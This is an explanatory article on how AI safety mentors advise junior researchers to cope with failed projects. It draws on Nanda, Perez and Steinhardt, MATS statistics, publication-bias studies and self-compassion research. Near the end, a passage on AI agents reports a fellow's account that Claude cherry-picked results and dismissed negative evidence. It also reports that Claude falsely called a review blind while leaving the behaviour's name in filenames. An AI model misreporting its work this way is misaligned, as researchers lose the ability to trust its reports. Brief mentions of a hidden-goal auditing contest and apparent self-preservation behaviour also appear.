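# Failed research projects: the advice given to AI safety researchers on coping with them

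## What are AI safety researchers told about failed projects?

AI safety researchers study how to make AI systems do what people want and how to notice when they don't. Many enter the field through short projects under an experienced mentor. Mentors commonly tell them that dead ends, stalled work and negative results are a normal part of research, and that they should judge themselves by what they learn rather than by whether a project works.

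Two mentors have set out this advice at length. Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the internals of AI models, meaning the numerical weights they acquire in training and the activations they compute as they run. By the time of an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, he had supervised about fifty junior researchers in four years. Ethan Perez, of the AI company Anthropic, studies language models through their behaviour, with experiments such as testing whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

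Both have mentored people through MATS, a programme in which established researchers supervise new ones, called fellows, on AI safety projects during a main phase of about twelve weeks. Nanda takes on about eight people every six months, puts them in pairs with one project per pair, and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* places MATS in the top tier of programmes for competitiveness, though it describes the ranking as partly impressionistic.

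### What counts as a failure

People use "failed" to describe different outcomes. One is a negative result, which still teaches the researcher something. For example, a researcher might suspect that a chat model stores a summary of the user's request at the marker that ends the user's turn (a hypothesis Nanda uses as an example), and experiments might show that it doesn't. Another outcome is a method that works, but no better than a simpler one. A researcher might make a model's replies more cheerful by altering its activations, then discover that a written instruction to be cheerful works equally well.

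Experiments may also be inconclusive. Nanda cites a contest in which Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model and had rival teams try to discover it. If interpretability tools help, the teams using them should win. Those teams came first and third, and a team without them came second. Nanda admires the design but calls the outcome ambiguous.

A project can stall even if no experiment has gone wrong, because the researcher has stopped learning anything new. Good research can also be scooped, meaning that someone else publishes the same finding first. AI governance research has fewer experiments that can go wrong, but *Advice to junior AI governance researchers* describes a typical failure in which someone works on a question for months before a colleague points out a consideration that would have reshaped the project at the start.

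A consolation that is true of one of these cases may be false of another. Researchers learn something when a hypothesis is refuted, for example, but a stalled project is by definition one they are no longer learning from.

### Nanda's four stages

In a series of posts in April 2025, Nanda divided research projects into four stages. He had supervised more than twenty papers by then, and he presented the stages as his own working model, not the definitive way to do research.

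In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem. During exploration, the researcher does not yet know which questions to ask, and the aim is to gather information by running many quick experiments, plotting the data in different ways and reading what the model writes. Understanding begins once the researcher has a hypothesis definite enough to write down and some idea of what evidence would count for or against it. In distillation, the researcher reduces the findings to a few claims, with enough evidence to persuade a sceptical outsider.

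At every stage of research, something happens that a newcomer is likely to take for failure but that Nanda calls ordinary. During ideation, newcomers have no good ideas of their own. Choosing problems well requires taste, an intuition for which lines of work will be productive, and in the third post, *My Research Process*, Nanda tells beginners to expect to have little of it and to rely on a mentor's. During exploration, they have no clear goal or obvious next step. During understanding, hypotheses turn out to be wrong, experiments are inconclusive, and crude methods work better than beautiful ones. Nanda calls this "totally fine and normal" and adds that it can be emotionally hard to accept. During distillation, researchers may find that their results are much messier than they looked and have to go back a stage or two. He writes that this "does not mean you've screwed anything up".

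Nanda's most specific claim is about juniors who get stuck early in a project. He argues that they think they are testing hypotheses when they are still exploring. He gave 80,000 Hours the example of researchers who want to know why a model behaves as if it were trying to preserve itself. They explore until they have a definite hypothesis, in this case that the model is confused. They can then test it by rewording part of the prompt to make the situation clearer, which should change what the model does if confusion is the cause. Juniors who expect to have a prediction like that in the first week will look back on the early weeks as a failure, even though they have not yet run a test that could have failed. Nanda said that exploration often takes up more than half of an interpretability project, and that people who do not recognise it as a stage "feel like they're failing".

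His advice is mostly practical. He suggests that researchers keep a list of standard things to try when they are stuck, such as changing the prompt, reading examples from the data, or setting a timer for five minutes and listing things to be curious about. He also wants them to ask themselves every day or two whether they have learned anything, and to change tools if they have not. Otherwise they could drift indefinitely and tell themselves they are still exploring. He bases his diagnosis on watching his own fellows, not on a systematic comparison, and he concedes that he filters for a certain kind of person.

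### What Nanda says about feelings, stakes and learning

The first of the April posts warns that research is hard and that readers should expect frustration and dead ends. It adds that impostor feelings, the belief that one is less able than others think and will be found out, are common, and that readers' standards are probably too high. It also recommends breaks, saying that they usually increase productive time. The second post describes the habits of mind of a good researcher, chiefly scepticism about one's own results, good prioritisation and speed. It asks readers to treat these as ideals and not to berate themselves for falling short.

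That post also argues that beginners should be less frightened than they are of having to act without knowing which next step is right, as researchers usually must. Nearly all the value of an early step is in what it teaches, and even a bad decision teaches something, so it is hard to have a really bad outcome. This assumes that the beginner will be around to use the lesson, which a fellow on a twelve-week program may not be able to count on.

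In *My Research Process*, Nanda compares a researcher's judgement to a neural network in training, which starts out poor and improves with data. These data come slowly. It takes minutes to learn whether a piece of code runs, but it can take months to learn whether a project was a good idea. So the researcher has to learn more from each project than whether it succeeded, by writing down a prediction and the reasons for it, pursuing the idea, and then working out what the prediction missed. Nanda says that people usually acquire conviction well before they acquire sound intuitions. Many of those he mentors start out much too attached to flawed ideas, and seeing some of these ideas fail tends to help. He also tells them not to blame themselves if their sense of strategy develops more slowly than their skill at running experiments, since feedback on strategy takes so much longer.

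In his September 2025 guide for newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, Nanda plans for projects to fail. After at most a month on the basics, the reader spends two to four weeks on miniature projects of one to five days each. Nanda calls these throwaway projects, and warns against attachment to the first one because "it was probably badly chosen". After each, the reader should spend at least an hour on a post-mortem, reviewing what worked, what went wrong and what to do differently. Longer work then proceeds in sprints of one or two weeks, each on a single project. At the end of each sprint, the reader decides whether to continue the project or drop it for another. Even at this stage, he writes, readers should expect projects to "often fail".

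Parts of the guide are less consoling. Nanda describes the feeling of being stuck as largely a matter of skill, and in the April posts he writes that skill in prioritising often separates a failed project from a great one. But he thinks the relevant skills can be learned and that a beginner should not expect to have them yet.

### Perez on experiments and on being scooped

Perez published a collection of research tips in 2024 and later updated it. One tip is "Every experiment is a win", by which Perez means that an experiment succeeds as long as the researcher is learning about the problem, even if what they tried did not work.

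He prefers this attitude to rooting for every experiment because it is more accurate and easier to sustain, given that many experiments will fail whatever the researcher hopes. He does not explain why it is more accurate, but a natural reading is that an experiment is meant to answer a question, so it is a mistake to count "no" as a loss. His claim that the attitude is easier to sustain is a psychological prediction, and he offers no evidence for it beyond experience. He adds that researchers can nearly always pivot to something interesting, because the newest models have been explored so little. Researchers on a project with diminishing returns easily come to think that it is the only direction available, and he finds that talking to other people usually corrects this.

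A reader who replied to Perez disputed how much researchers learn from failure. The reader argued that abstract ideas in deep learning are hard and perhaps impossible to falsify, and that failing to get one idea to work yields little knowledge that carries over to others. Nanda's comments to 80,000 Hours lend some support to the objection. Ordinary software tends to report where it broke, whereas faulty machine learning code just performs badly. When a method fails, the researcher therefore often cannot tell whether the idea is wrong or the code has a bug. The reader concluded that researchers should try many distinct approaches quickly, which is close to what Perez recommends. But "every experiment" looks too strong, because researchers learn much less about the world from a failure of unknown cause than from a clean negative result.

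Perez says researchers are almost never scooped. Junior researchers, as he once did, overestimate how similar other people's work is to their own. Someone studying whether a model's step-by-step reasoning is faithful may panic at a new paper on step-by-step reasoning, even though the two projects differ in motivation and research question. Few people work on alignment, so real duplication is rare. He also argues that even a real scoop is a win, because somebody else has done part of the work and the researcher can build on it. Matching results support each other, and a difference between them is worth explaining. The results might differ, for example, because one team studied a model before it was trained on human feedback and the other studied it afterwards. However, the rarity of scoops depends on the size of the field, which can change. His second argument is also about knowledge and doesn't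 address credit, which is often what upsets the person who was scooped.

### Three claims in one piece of advice

The advice mixes three claims that need different kinds of support: a factual claim that failure is common, a claim about method that a failure teaches the researcher something useful, and a claim about self-worth that a failed project is not a judgment of the person who ran it. None of these implies the others. Failure could be common without teaching anything, and a researcher could learn a lot from a failure, including something about their own ability.

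Nanda and Perez both say that failure is common, though neither gives a rate. Both also say that it is informative, Perez more flatly and Nanda with more emphasis on predictions and post-mortems. They address self-worth mostly indirectly. Perez's remark about sustainability concerns morale. Nanda comes closer to addressing self-worth when he offers reassurance about messy results and warns about impostor feelings, but he never argues the point.

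Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gets closer to arguing it in *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*. He has also written on questions of strategy, such as whether AI could make this the most important century in history. He calls such questions wicked problems because the goal keeps changing and there is no clear way to measure progress. He says being stuck is part of the process. In 2007 GiveWell set itself a Thanksgiving deadline to publish recommendations on five causes. The staff worked through the night and cut large amounts of material, but published the first on December 6 and finished the rest around May. Karnofsky attributes the delay to the staff having no idea how much work lay ahead, not to their working too little. He warns that treating such a missed deadline as a personal failing is a recipe for "a shame spiral". He suggests talking to a colleague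 who will ask how long such things usually take, not what the failure shows about the researcher as a person.

Karnofsky thinks it is possible to make no progress and still feel broadly on track, especially for someone who has already finished a few projects. He stays calm when stuck because he has been stuck before and finished anyway, which is experience that a junior researcher on a first fellowship doesn't have.

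Lawrence Chan makes the claim about self-worth explicitly, though more about jobs and applications than projects. In *Evaluations (of new AI safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023), he writes that failing at a single job "does not mean that you are incompetent". He had met people who gave up on AI safety after rejections from MATS and another programme. He argues that evaluations of new researchers are very noisy, as are people's assessments of themselves. He attributes his poor last two years as a doctoral student partly to depression and partly to a bad fit between his skills and academia. He also mentions that a preprint server twice rejected one of Nanda's papers, and that a leading conference later selected an updated version for a spotlight.

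A failed project is still some evidence about a person's ability, though it is noisy, and Chan grants that poor performance in a research job tells more than a rejection does. One failure should therefore lower a person's opinion of their own ability a little, but much less than it usually does. *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, by a former MATS participant, similarly advises that people can make several mistakes and still find work in the field, and that the first failure is probably not the time to give up.

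*If you fail, you will still be loved and can be happy*, addressed to the effective altruism movement, to which many AI safety researchers belong, says that a person's worth does not depend on their success. The author warns that someone who believes this can still suffer badly from thinking that other people's regard for them depends on it. The author had felt this despite a strong sense of self-worth, and had heard people revise their opinion of someone's innate talent because of how an internship went. The author was glad that others had discussed what the person could have done better and continued to support them. Which response a junior researcher gets depends on their colleagues and mentors, not on the researcher's own attitude.

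## How often does research fail, and when should a project be dropped?

How much a failed project should worry a junior researcher depends partly on how often other researchers' projects fail. Nanda, in *How I Think About My Research Process*, and Perez, in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, both warn that failure is common. Neither says that most projects fail, though a newcomer could easily read them that way. Perez is also writing about single experiments, and a project can succeed after dozens of its experiments fail.

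### Counts from AI safety

Nobody seems to have published a count of abandoned or null projects in AI safety, but MATS does count what its fellows produce. Its *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 fellows who continued after the main phase. About 75% of them published results in some form, such as a paper, forum post or codebase, and conferences accepted 57% of those. In the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 68% of alumni had published alignment work during or since the programme, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. A later analysis, *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, uses a tracker with 584 entries that records each fellow's papers and citations. All these figures are per person rather than per project, so a fellow who drops three ideas and publishes the fourth is counted only as a success.

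Sempere, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), came closer to counting failures. The Long-Term Future Fund pays for AI safety and related work, and Sempere searched online for the outcomes of 23 of its grants after at least two years. Eleven had gone as well as expected or better, six had gone worse, and there was very little information about the other six. The failure rate was 52% if all six of those failed and 26% if none did. Sempere refers to "a 30 to 40% success rate", which is lower than the 48% success rate by number of grants but close to the 40% by dollars.

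These grants are a loose guide to how often research fails, since one paid for YouTube videos about AI alignment and another for a community centre in Moscow. Sempere was at first inclined to treat silence from grantees as a sign of failure, but follow-up showed that some of them had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

### Why published papers make failure look rare

A newcomer who estimates the failure rate by reading papers will greatly underestimate it. Psychologists can measure this because some of their journals offer Registered Reports, for which reviewers assess a study's plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared all 71 Registered Reports that psychologists had published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses.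 The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

Researchers might pick the new format for ideas they already doubt, which could explain some of that gap. But Scheel and colleagues think it plausible that selective publication, false positives, or both affect ordinary papers more.

In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits traced 221 studies from 2002 to 2012 to find out what happened to unpublished results. The studies came from a US programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists on representative samples of Americans. The programme reviews every proposal and records every study, so they could include unpublished work and assume that all the studies met a decent standard. When they could find no trace of a paper, they emailed the researchers. Most or all of the hypotheses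 held up in 41% of the studies, and most or all failed in 22%. The rest had mixed results.

About 60% of the studies with strong results were published, compared with 20% of those with null results. Among the studies that were written up, the strength of the results made no significant difference to publication, so journals were not obviously to blame. The researchers had not written up 65% of the null results. Of the 26 who explained why in detail, 15 thought a null result had no chance of publication, though some of them found theirs interesting. Nine had moved on to other work. Two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

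Unwritten papers probably do not account for the whole gap in psychology. Suppose that 44% of hypotheses succeed, as in the Registered Reports, and that researchers publish 60% of the successes and 20% of the failures. About 70% of published results would then be positive, not 96%. This is only a rough check, because the fields differ, but it suggests that there is another cause too, such as researchers reanalysing null results until they look positive. None of these studies covered AI safety, where researchers can post a negative result on a forum without going through a journal. They still have to write it up, though, and most of the null results in the survey programme were never written up.

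Abandoned projects are hard to study because they rarely leave records. The Internet Engineering Task Force, where engineers agree on technical standards for the internet, is an exception because its public archive holds every draft, including abandoned ones. Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino followed 16,091 proposals through the archive in *Learning When to Quit* (2018). The organisation published 24% of them, and the engineers who proposed the rest abandoned them after an average of about two versions. Of the proposals that started inside one of the organisation's working groups, 56% were published, compared with about 14% of the others. A proposal needs broad agreement to succeed, so some of these failures were sound ideas that other engineers did not want.

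### What counts as a project, and as a failure

Whether most projects fail depends on how failure is defined. Among the survey experiments, the failure rate was 22% if failure means that a study's hypotheses mostly did not hold up, 52% if it means that the study never reached a journal, and 59% if it means that the study did not find strong support for its hypotheses. Publication is not a reliable measure of success. Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors were not sceptical enough.

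Whether a project fails can also depend on the goal the researcher sets. *Beware the will-o'-the-wisp! and other lessons* describes its author's master's thesis on training AI systems from human preferences. The idea was to ask people about the examples that would teach the system most, rather than random ones. The stated goal was to make this method work, so every sign that it might not was a sign of personal failure, and if it had failed for unclear reasons, there would have been little to report. In hindsight, the author would have set out to learn whether the method worked and why. The same experiments could then have succeeded whatever their results.

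The failure rate depends as much on how much work counts as one project. Someone who follows Nanda's advice will have a high failure rate if they count each miniature project and sprint separately, but may have a low one if they count only the piece of work they finally committed to. One MATS team in early 2026 spent about five of its twelve weeks on small experiments in search of a project worth doing, while most teams, by one member's account, spent two weeks at most. The team could have described those five weeks as a string of failed projects or as the start of a single project.

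There is therefore good evidence that research projects often fail, at least outside AI safety. Whether most of them fail depends on which reasonable definition of failure is used.

### Steinhardt's method for failing sooner

If many projects are going to fail, it helps to find out early which ones. Nanda and Perez both recommend *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), an essay by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt on the order in which to tackle the parts of an uncertain project. Steinhardt used to finish all the easy parts first, then meet a fundamental obstacle in the hard one and have to throw the plan away. He made little progress for over a year. After changing his approach, he completed a project every four months on average, though he says other changes also helped.

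His rule is to start with whatever gives the most information per unit of time. Suppose that a project has several parts and that all of them must succeed. A part deserves to come early if it is likely to fail, since a failure makes the other parts unnecessary, and also if it is quick. Steinhardt combines the two in a failure rate. Let a task take time T and succeed with probability p. If a failure is equally likely to come to light at any moment of the work, at a constant rate λ, then the chance of getting to the end without one is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to p gives

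λ = ln(1/p) / T

and the researcher should do the tasks in descending order of λ.

He also gives a simpler calculation, the time a researcher can expect to save by doing one task before another. The two methods give different answers in his main example.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% | 40% |
| Duration | 30 minutes | 240 minutes |
| Expected time saved by doing it first | 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes | 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes |
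| Failure rate | ln(1/0.9) / 30 ≈ 0.0035 per minute | ln(1/0.4) / 240 ≈ 0.0038 per minute |

Expected time saved is a reason to start with the easy task, but the failure rates are a reason to start with the hard one, because the two calculations make different assumptions about when a researcher learns that a task has failed. The time-saved calculation assumes that this happens only at the end, so anyone who starts with the hard task spends the full four hours on it. The failure-rate calculation assumes that the problem can surface at any point. Many attempts at the hard task would then end early, so trying it first would take only about 157 minutes on average.

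The choice matters little here because, on either assumption, the better order saves only a few minutes. The methods agree when more time is at stake. Steinhardt also compares a 12-hour task that has a 90% chance of success with a 2-hour task that has a 65% chance. Starting with the short task saves 4.2 hours in expectation, while starting with the long one saves 0.2. Comparing failure rates also favors doing the short task first.

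Researchers seldom know these probabilities, and Steinhardt says that the numbers in his examples are made up. His advice on de-risking, which does not depend on them, is to run the quickest test that could show each part to be infeasible before building anything in full. Someone who needs a large dataset can download a few thousand examples and read some of them before spending days on the rest. Someone building a system with one difficult component can first put in a fake version that is given the answers. If the system still performs badly, the real component would not make it work.

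Another quick test is to try the simplest available method. The thesis on human preferences compared its new method with two simple ones but missed a third, which unexpectedly solved part of the problem. Its author thinks a few minutes listing other simple methods would have saved a week of meaningless experiments.

According to Steinhardt, a researcher who says "I tried X and it didn't work" has usually tried only one of perhaps a thousand ways of doing X. Steinhardt therefore asks why each attempt failed, and looks for a reason that would rule out the whole approach. He once spent months on a series of approaches before realising that they were all failing for the same reason, which he could have worked out from the data he had after the first couple of weeks.

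### Nanda's rules for changing course

Steinhardt's method requires a list of the project's parts, which a researcher who is still exploring doesn't have. To apply Nanda's rules, a researcher only has to track time and judge honestly whether they have learned anything new. In a miniature project, Nanda advises changing approach after two hours without learning anything, and says it is fine to pick another problem after two or three dead ends. For larger projects, Nanda suggests trying a different approach after more than five hours without learning anything, and seriously considering a pivot after more than two days. At the end of each sprint, the default is to pivot unless the project seems truly promising.

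The time limit restarts whenever the researcher learns something, including from a clear negative result. The weakness of this rule is that the researcher has to judge what counts as learning, and someone attached to an idea can find a small lesson in almost anything. Nanda bases the limits on his experience as a mentor and offers no data to show that five hours is better than ten.

This is compatible with Steinhardt's view that losing motivation after a few failed attempts does not rule an idea out, because a researcher can drop an idea without believing it is wrong if something else looks like a better use of the next two weeks. One commenter on Perez's tips builds on his point about unexplored models, adding that a researcher who is badly stuck has probably used up the easy discoveries nearby.

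Ganglmair and colleagues modelled how people who write internet standards decide whether to keep revising a proposal or drop it. They estimated that about 60% of proposals could have won agreement, and that each revision of such a proposal had about a 17% chance of winning it. On those figures, a writer who starts out 60% confident should gradually lose confidence, to about 51% after two unsuccessful revisions and 37% after five. In simulations of writers with mistaken expectations, overconfidence did more harm than pessimism, which is some evidence for dropping projects by default.

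Yet only about a third of the proposals that could have succeeded did, so authors gave up on many that had a chance. Nanda also warns against giving up too early. He says that people who constantly switch without exploring anything properly will learn nothing. Beginners who keep changing ideas also never learn how to get unstuck. He observes that some people spend too long on one line of work while others never commit to any, and he asks readers to follow whichever advice corrects their own habit. Beginners may not know which habit they have, but a mentor who has watched them work for a few weeks is more likely to know.

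### What a run of failures shows

Suppose that each project has a 20% chance of success and that the outcomes are independent. The chance of five failures in a row is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. One researcher in three would start out with five failures even if they were all equally good. (This rate and the ones below are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones.)

But researchers differ in ability, so failures do give some information about it. If a stronger researcher succeeds 30% of the time and a weaker one 15%, the stronger one has about a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, and the weaker one about 44%. A newcomer who at first is equally likely to be either would have a 55% chance of being the weaker kind after one failure, and about 73% after five. If the sixth project succeeded, that chance would fall to 57%.

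The result depends heavily on how much the two kinds of researcher differ in their success rates. If the stronger one succeeded half the time and the weaker one a tenth of the time, five failures would make it 95% likely that the newcomer was the weaker kind. The result also depends on whether the failures are independent. Steinhardt's months of failed approaches all had the same cause, so they were little more evidence of his ability than one failure would have been. The same applies to a newcomer whose five projects all came from one unpromising idea that a mentor had.

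Skill can also change. Among proposed internet standards, the most experienced author on a successful proposal had completed about 22 earlier ones on average, compared with 13.5 for an abandoned proposal. Authors may have improved with practice, or those who kept failing may have left. Either way, a run of early failures is stronger evidence about a researcher's present skill than about what they will be able to do after twenty projects.

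### AI agents and the cost of a failed experiment

AI coding agents, which write and run code with little supervision, have made it much quicker to find out that an idea doesn't work. Perez gives the speed of implementing ideas 45% of the weight in his description of a good collaborator. A reader commenting on *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* doubted that speed still matters so much, because anyone with an agent can now run a batch of experiments on an idea soon after discussing it. The reader thought the hard part is keeping a sense of direction and understanding the results.

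Faster work also changes the order in which tasks should be done. If an agent cut Steinhardt's four-hour task to one hour and left its chance of success at 40%, its failure rate would quadruple to about 0.015 per minute. Both of his methods would then put it ahead of the easy task. Agents make it sensible to try risky ideas earlier, and to try more of them.

The computing power for a failed experiment can still be expensive, however quickly an agent writes the code. MATS budgeted $1,000 per fellow per week for computing power in early 2026, and a few fellows whose experiments involved reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, spent more than $40,000 in three months.

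Agents can also hide a failure. A fellow who attended MATS from January to March 2026 reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, cherry-picked results, made claims that the experiments did not support, and dismissed negative evidence as noise. When the fellow asked for a blind review, in which other agents would read a dataset and guess what behaviour it showed, Claude often left the behaviour's name in the filename and then reported that the review had been blind. Newer models may do this less, but a researcher who relies on a misleading report loses the main benefit of a quick experiment and may spend weeks on an idea that has already failed. Nanda's guide recommends that before writing up a result, researchers reimplement by hand any key experiment that an AI mostly wrote.

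## Where did the advice come from, and does it help people cope?

By 2010, scientific journals had published much of the advice that Nanda and Perez give junior researchers. One influence on them is documented, since both recommend Steinhardt's essay on failing early. Their advice also resembles three older pieces by life scientists, in places very closely, but this does not show that either mentor borrowed from them.

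### Older advice on failure in science

In *The importance of stupidity in scientific research*, Schwartz (2008) describes meeting a friend from graduate school who had left science for law because research made her feel stupid. Schwartz, a biologist, realised that it made him feel stupid too, and that he had got used to it. Students do well in science courses by knowing the right answers, but in research nobody has the answers yet. In his third year as a doctoral student, he asked the chemist Henry Taube, who won a Nobel Prize two years later, how to solve a problem, and Taube didn't know. Schwartz concluded that nobody did. He found this liberating, and solved the problem in a couple of days by trying a few things.

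He thinks doctoral programmes do students a disservice by not making them understand how hard research is. Scientists can get things wrong time after time, he writes, and "feel perfectly fine as long as we learn something each time". That is very close to Perez's "Every experiment is a win". The essay had reached more than a million people by 2020, according to its publisher's page *Why is stupidity in scientific research important?*

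Schwartz's claim covers only the ignorance that everyone shares at the edge of a subject. He explicitly excludes "relative stupidity", in which the other students understand the material and you don't, and the case of bright people whose talents do not suit their field. A fellow whose project goes nowhere while other fellows get results may be worried about either problem, and Schwartz offers no reassurance about them.

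Papers read as if the researchers had gone straight from a question, A, to its answer, B. In *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, the biologist Uri Alon (2009) argues that people who expect research to go like this find every detour intolerable. Partway through, most projects enter a phase he calls "the cloud", when the experiments stop working and the assumptions behind them seem wrong. Some researchers in the cloud notice a new problem, C, in the material they already have, and can switch to it if it is more interesting and more feasible than B. He thinks mentors should support students until they come out of the cloud.

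Nanda says something similar about exploration and pivots, but his junior researchers are lost because they do not have a hypothesis yet, whereas Alon's students became lost when their plan failed.

The two also disagree about how to begin. Alon does not let new students and postdocs commit to a problem for their first three months, which they spend reading, talking and planning. Nanda advises newcomers to pick something quickly and expect to throw it away. A fellow who followed Alon's rule at MATS would use up the whole main phase, though Alon grants that not everyone has time for a long search. He also recommends giving beginning graduate students an easy problem, because early success builds confidence. This makes a first failure less likely, which may help a nervous beginner more than advice on coping with one.

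Stefan (2010), in *A CV of failures*, suggested that scientists keep a second CV that lists every rejected application, proposal and paper. It would remind them of their setbacks and help colleagues shake off a rejection. Johannes Haushofer, then at Princeton, posted his on 23 April 2016, according to Princeton University's *Failures aside, Haushofer reaches across disciplines to tackle poverty* (2016). He credits Stefan with the idea. In *CV of Failures*, he explains that most of what he tries fails, but other people see only his successes, so they blame themselves for their own failures when the cause is often chance. He lists the degree programmes, employers, journals and funders that turned him down. In the last entry, he complains that the list has received "way more attention" than all his academic work.

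Apart from the joke at the end, Haushofer's list contains only rejections. It leaves out failed experiments, so a newcomer cannot learn from it how often his research failed. Chan's remark that a preprint server twice rejected one of Nanda's papers offers the same kind of comfort, but it also doesn't show how often Nanda's research failed.

The newspaper columnist Sonia Sodha argued that only successful people can afford to publish a CV of failures, and that doing so could suggest that anyone who keeps trying will succeed. *Sharing the Failures* (Jaschik, 2016) reports that she would rather see successful people publish a "CV of good fortune". Scientific American's *Why Are Scientists So Fascinated by Rejection?* adds that a record of rejection circulates only when its owner has done well enough to make the rejections look mistaken. Advice from mentors has the same bias. Schwartz, Nanda and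 Perez all failed at things, carried on and did well. Their careers are good evidence that a researcher can fail and still succeed, but not of how often that happens, because people who carried on and did badly rarely write advice for beginners.

### Why the same failure hurts some people more

Some psychologists explain the difference by contingent self-worth, which is self-esteem that depends on success in a particular domain. *Seeking Self-Esteem* (Crocker and Park, 2003) describes a model that Crocker developed with Wolfe. In the model, an event raises or lowers a person's self-esteem from its typical level only if they see the event as relevant to something on which they have staked their worth, such as academic competence, other people's approval or being virtuous. Two fellows could therefore get the same null result, and only one of them would think less of themselves.

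Crocker, Sommers and Luhtanen tested this on college seniors applying to graduate school. The students first answered a questionnaire about what their self-esteem depended on. From 15 February to 15 April, they then rated their self-esteem and mood online twice a week and on any day when they heard from a programme. The more a student's self-worth depended on being good at school, the more their self-esteem rose on days with an acceptance and fell on days with a rejection, compared with days without news. No other measured source of self-worth predicted both changes.

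Students who had not staked their self-worth on academic success still felt bad when a programme rejected them, but their self-esteem did not fall. This is probably the most that mentors can hope for from their advice. *The Costly Pursuit of Self-Esteem* (Crocker and Park, 2004) describes it as the difference between "I failed" and "I am a failure". One student who had staked a lot of self-worth on academic success wrote that getting in would reassure them that they belonged in the field. Another, who had staked less, did not think admission placed a value on them as a person, and added that they still had a lot to learn.

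The study does not show that a mentor can move someone from the first group to the second. The researchers did not choose what each student's self-worth depended on, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Crocker and Park think these dependencies form over many years, starting in childhood, and are fairly stable. It is easier to swap one specific source of worth for another, such as skill in chemistry for skill in psychology, than to stop caring about being clever.

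A fellow could accept the advice to judge themselves by what they learn and still base all their self-worth on research, now on learning quickly instead of on getting results. They would cope better with a clear negative result, but not with a stalled project that teaches them nothing or a partner who learns faster.

Crocker and Park also argue that people who are trying to prove their worth work in ways that make failure more likely. Such people dispute criticism, and when they are unsure of success they may procrastinate, which lowers their chances but gives them an excuse if they fail. A researcher like this has a reason to put off the test Steinhardt would run first, a quick one that could show the project won't work.

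### Does kindness make people complacent?

A mentor might worry that a fellow who feels fine about failing will stop trying. Psychologists have studied this attitude to failure as self-compassion, which means treating oneself warmly in difficult times and seeing mistakes as part of being human. Unlike self-esteem, it does not require people to think well of themselves.

*Self-Compassion Increases Self-Improvement Motivation* (Breines and Chen, 2012) describes four experiments. In the one closest to research, 86 Berkeley students took a hard vocabulary test and answered about 40% of the questions correctly. They could then study for a second test for as long as they liked. Before studying, one group read that many students have difficulty with such tests and that they should try not to be too hard on themselves. A second group read that they must be intelligent to have got into Berkeley. A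 third group read neither.

| Message after the first test | Average study time | Average score on the second test |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty is common, don't be too hard on yourself | 307 seconds | 7.4 out of 10 |
| You must be intelligent | 230 seconds | 6.9 |
| None | 203 seconds | 7.0 |

The first message is almost what Nanda tells beginners, and the second is like assuring a fellow that MATS would not have admitted them if they lacked talent. The kinder message did not make students lazy, but the evidence that it made them work harder is weak. The difference in study time across the three groups was barely statistically significant, and the difference between the two messages was not significant. Study times also varied about twice as much in the first group as in the others, so a few very diligent students may account for much of the gap. Test scores did not differ significantly.

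The other three experiments mostly measured what people said. For example, 91 students recalled something they had done wrong and felt guilty about. Those who then wrote to themselves with kindness and understanding reported a stronger desire to make amends and avoid repeating it (4.97 on a seven-point scale) than those who wrote about their good qualities (4.11) or a hobby (4.36). In another experiment, 73 adults thought about a personal weakness and chose whom they would like to meet. Of the 18 in the self-compassion group, 15 chose someone who had overcome a similar weakness, compared with 11 of the 25 who had written about a hobby. Breines and Chen did not follow participants long enough to see whether they changed.

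No direct replication of the study-time experiment seems to have appeared. There is more research on whether self-compassion makes people feel better. *Does psychoeducation help people to respond to goal lapses with self-compassion* (Biskas et al., 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 27 studies in which programmes that taught self-compassion reduced stress, anxiety, depression and self-criticism, mostly by a moderate amount. It also cites a meta-analysis of 60 studies which found that self-compassionate people tend to have more confidence in their ability to reach goals. This is a correlation, and confident people may find it easier to be kind to themselves. *Self-Compassion* (2022), a review by the psychologist whose theory most of this work uses, calls it a myth that self-compassion undermines motivation. The evidence supports that claim, but it does not yet show that self-compassion improves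 people's work.

Job seekers face repeated rejection, so they resemble fellows more closely than students who have failed one vocabulary test do. In *Testing a Self-Compassion Intervention Among Job Seekers*, a self-compassion exercise improved job seekers' mood by making them less self-critical.

People's beliefs about self-compassion may also affect how much they practise it. In *Beliefs About Self-Compassion*, Chwyl, Chen and Zaki led some participants to think well of it and others to think badly of it. Five to seven days later, the first group responded to their own difficulties with more self-compassion than the second. If that holds for researchers, a fellow might benefit from hearing a mentor they respect say that being kind to oneself is compatible with high standards.

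Nobody appears to have tested the mentors' advice itself. A test would have to give the advice to only one of two groups of junior researchers, then follow both groups through some failed projects to see how they felt and what they did next. The existing experiments support the advice only indirectly, because a failed vocabulary test takes up a few minutes of a student's time, whereas a failed project can take up most of a fellow's programme.

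### Do people learn from their own failures?

Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019), in *Not Learning From Failure*, found that people often learn less from failure than from success, even when both contain the same information. Their participants answered questions with two possible answers and then found out whether they were right, so being told they were wrong also revealed the correct answer. On a later test, they remembered less from the questions they had answered incorrectly.

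Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach attribute people's difficulty learning from their own failures to the fact that failure threatens their self-image, so they stop paying attention. In support, they found that people learned as much from others' failures as from others' successes.

Perez's "Every experiment is a win" is true of the information a well-designed experiment provides, but whether the researcher learns from it depends partly on how they react. Research failures are also usually harder to learn from than the failures in these studies, because a method that doesn't work seldom shows which other method would.

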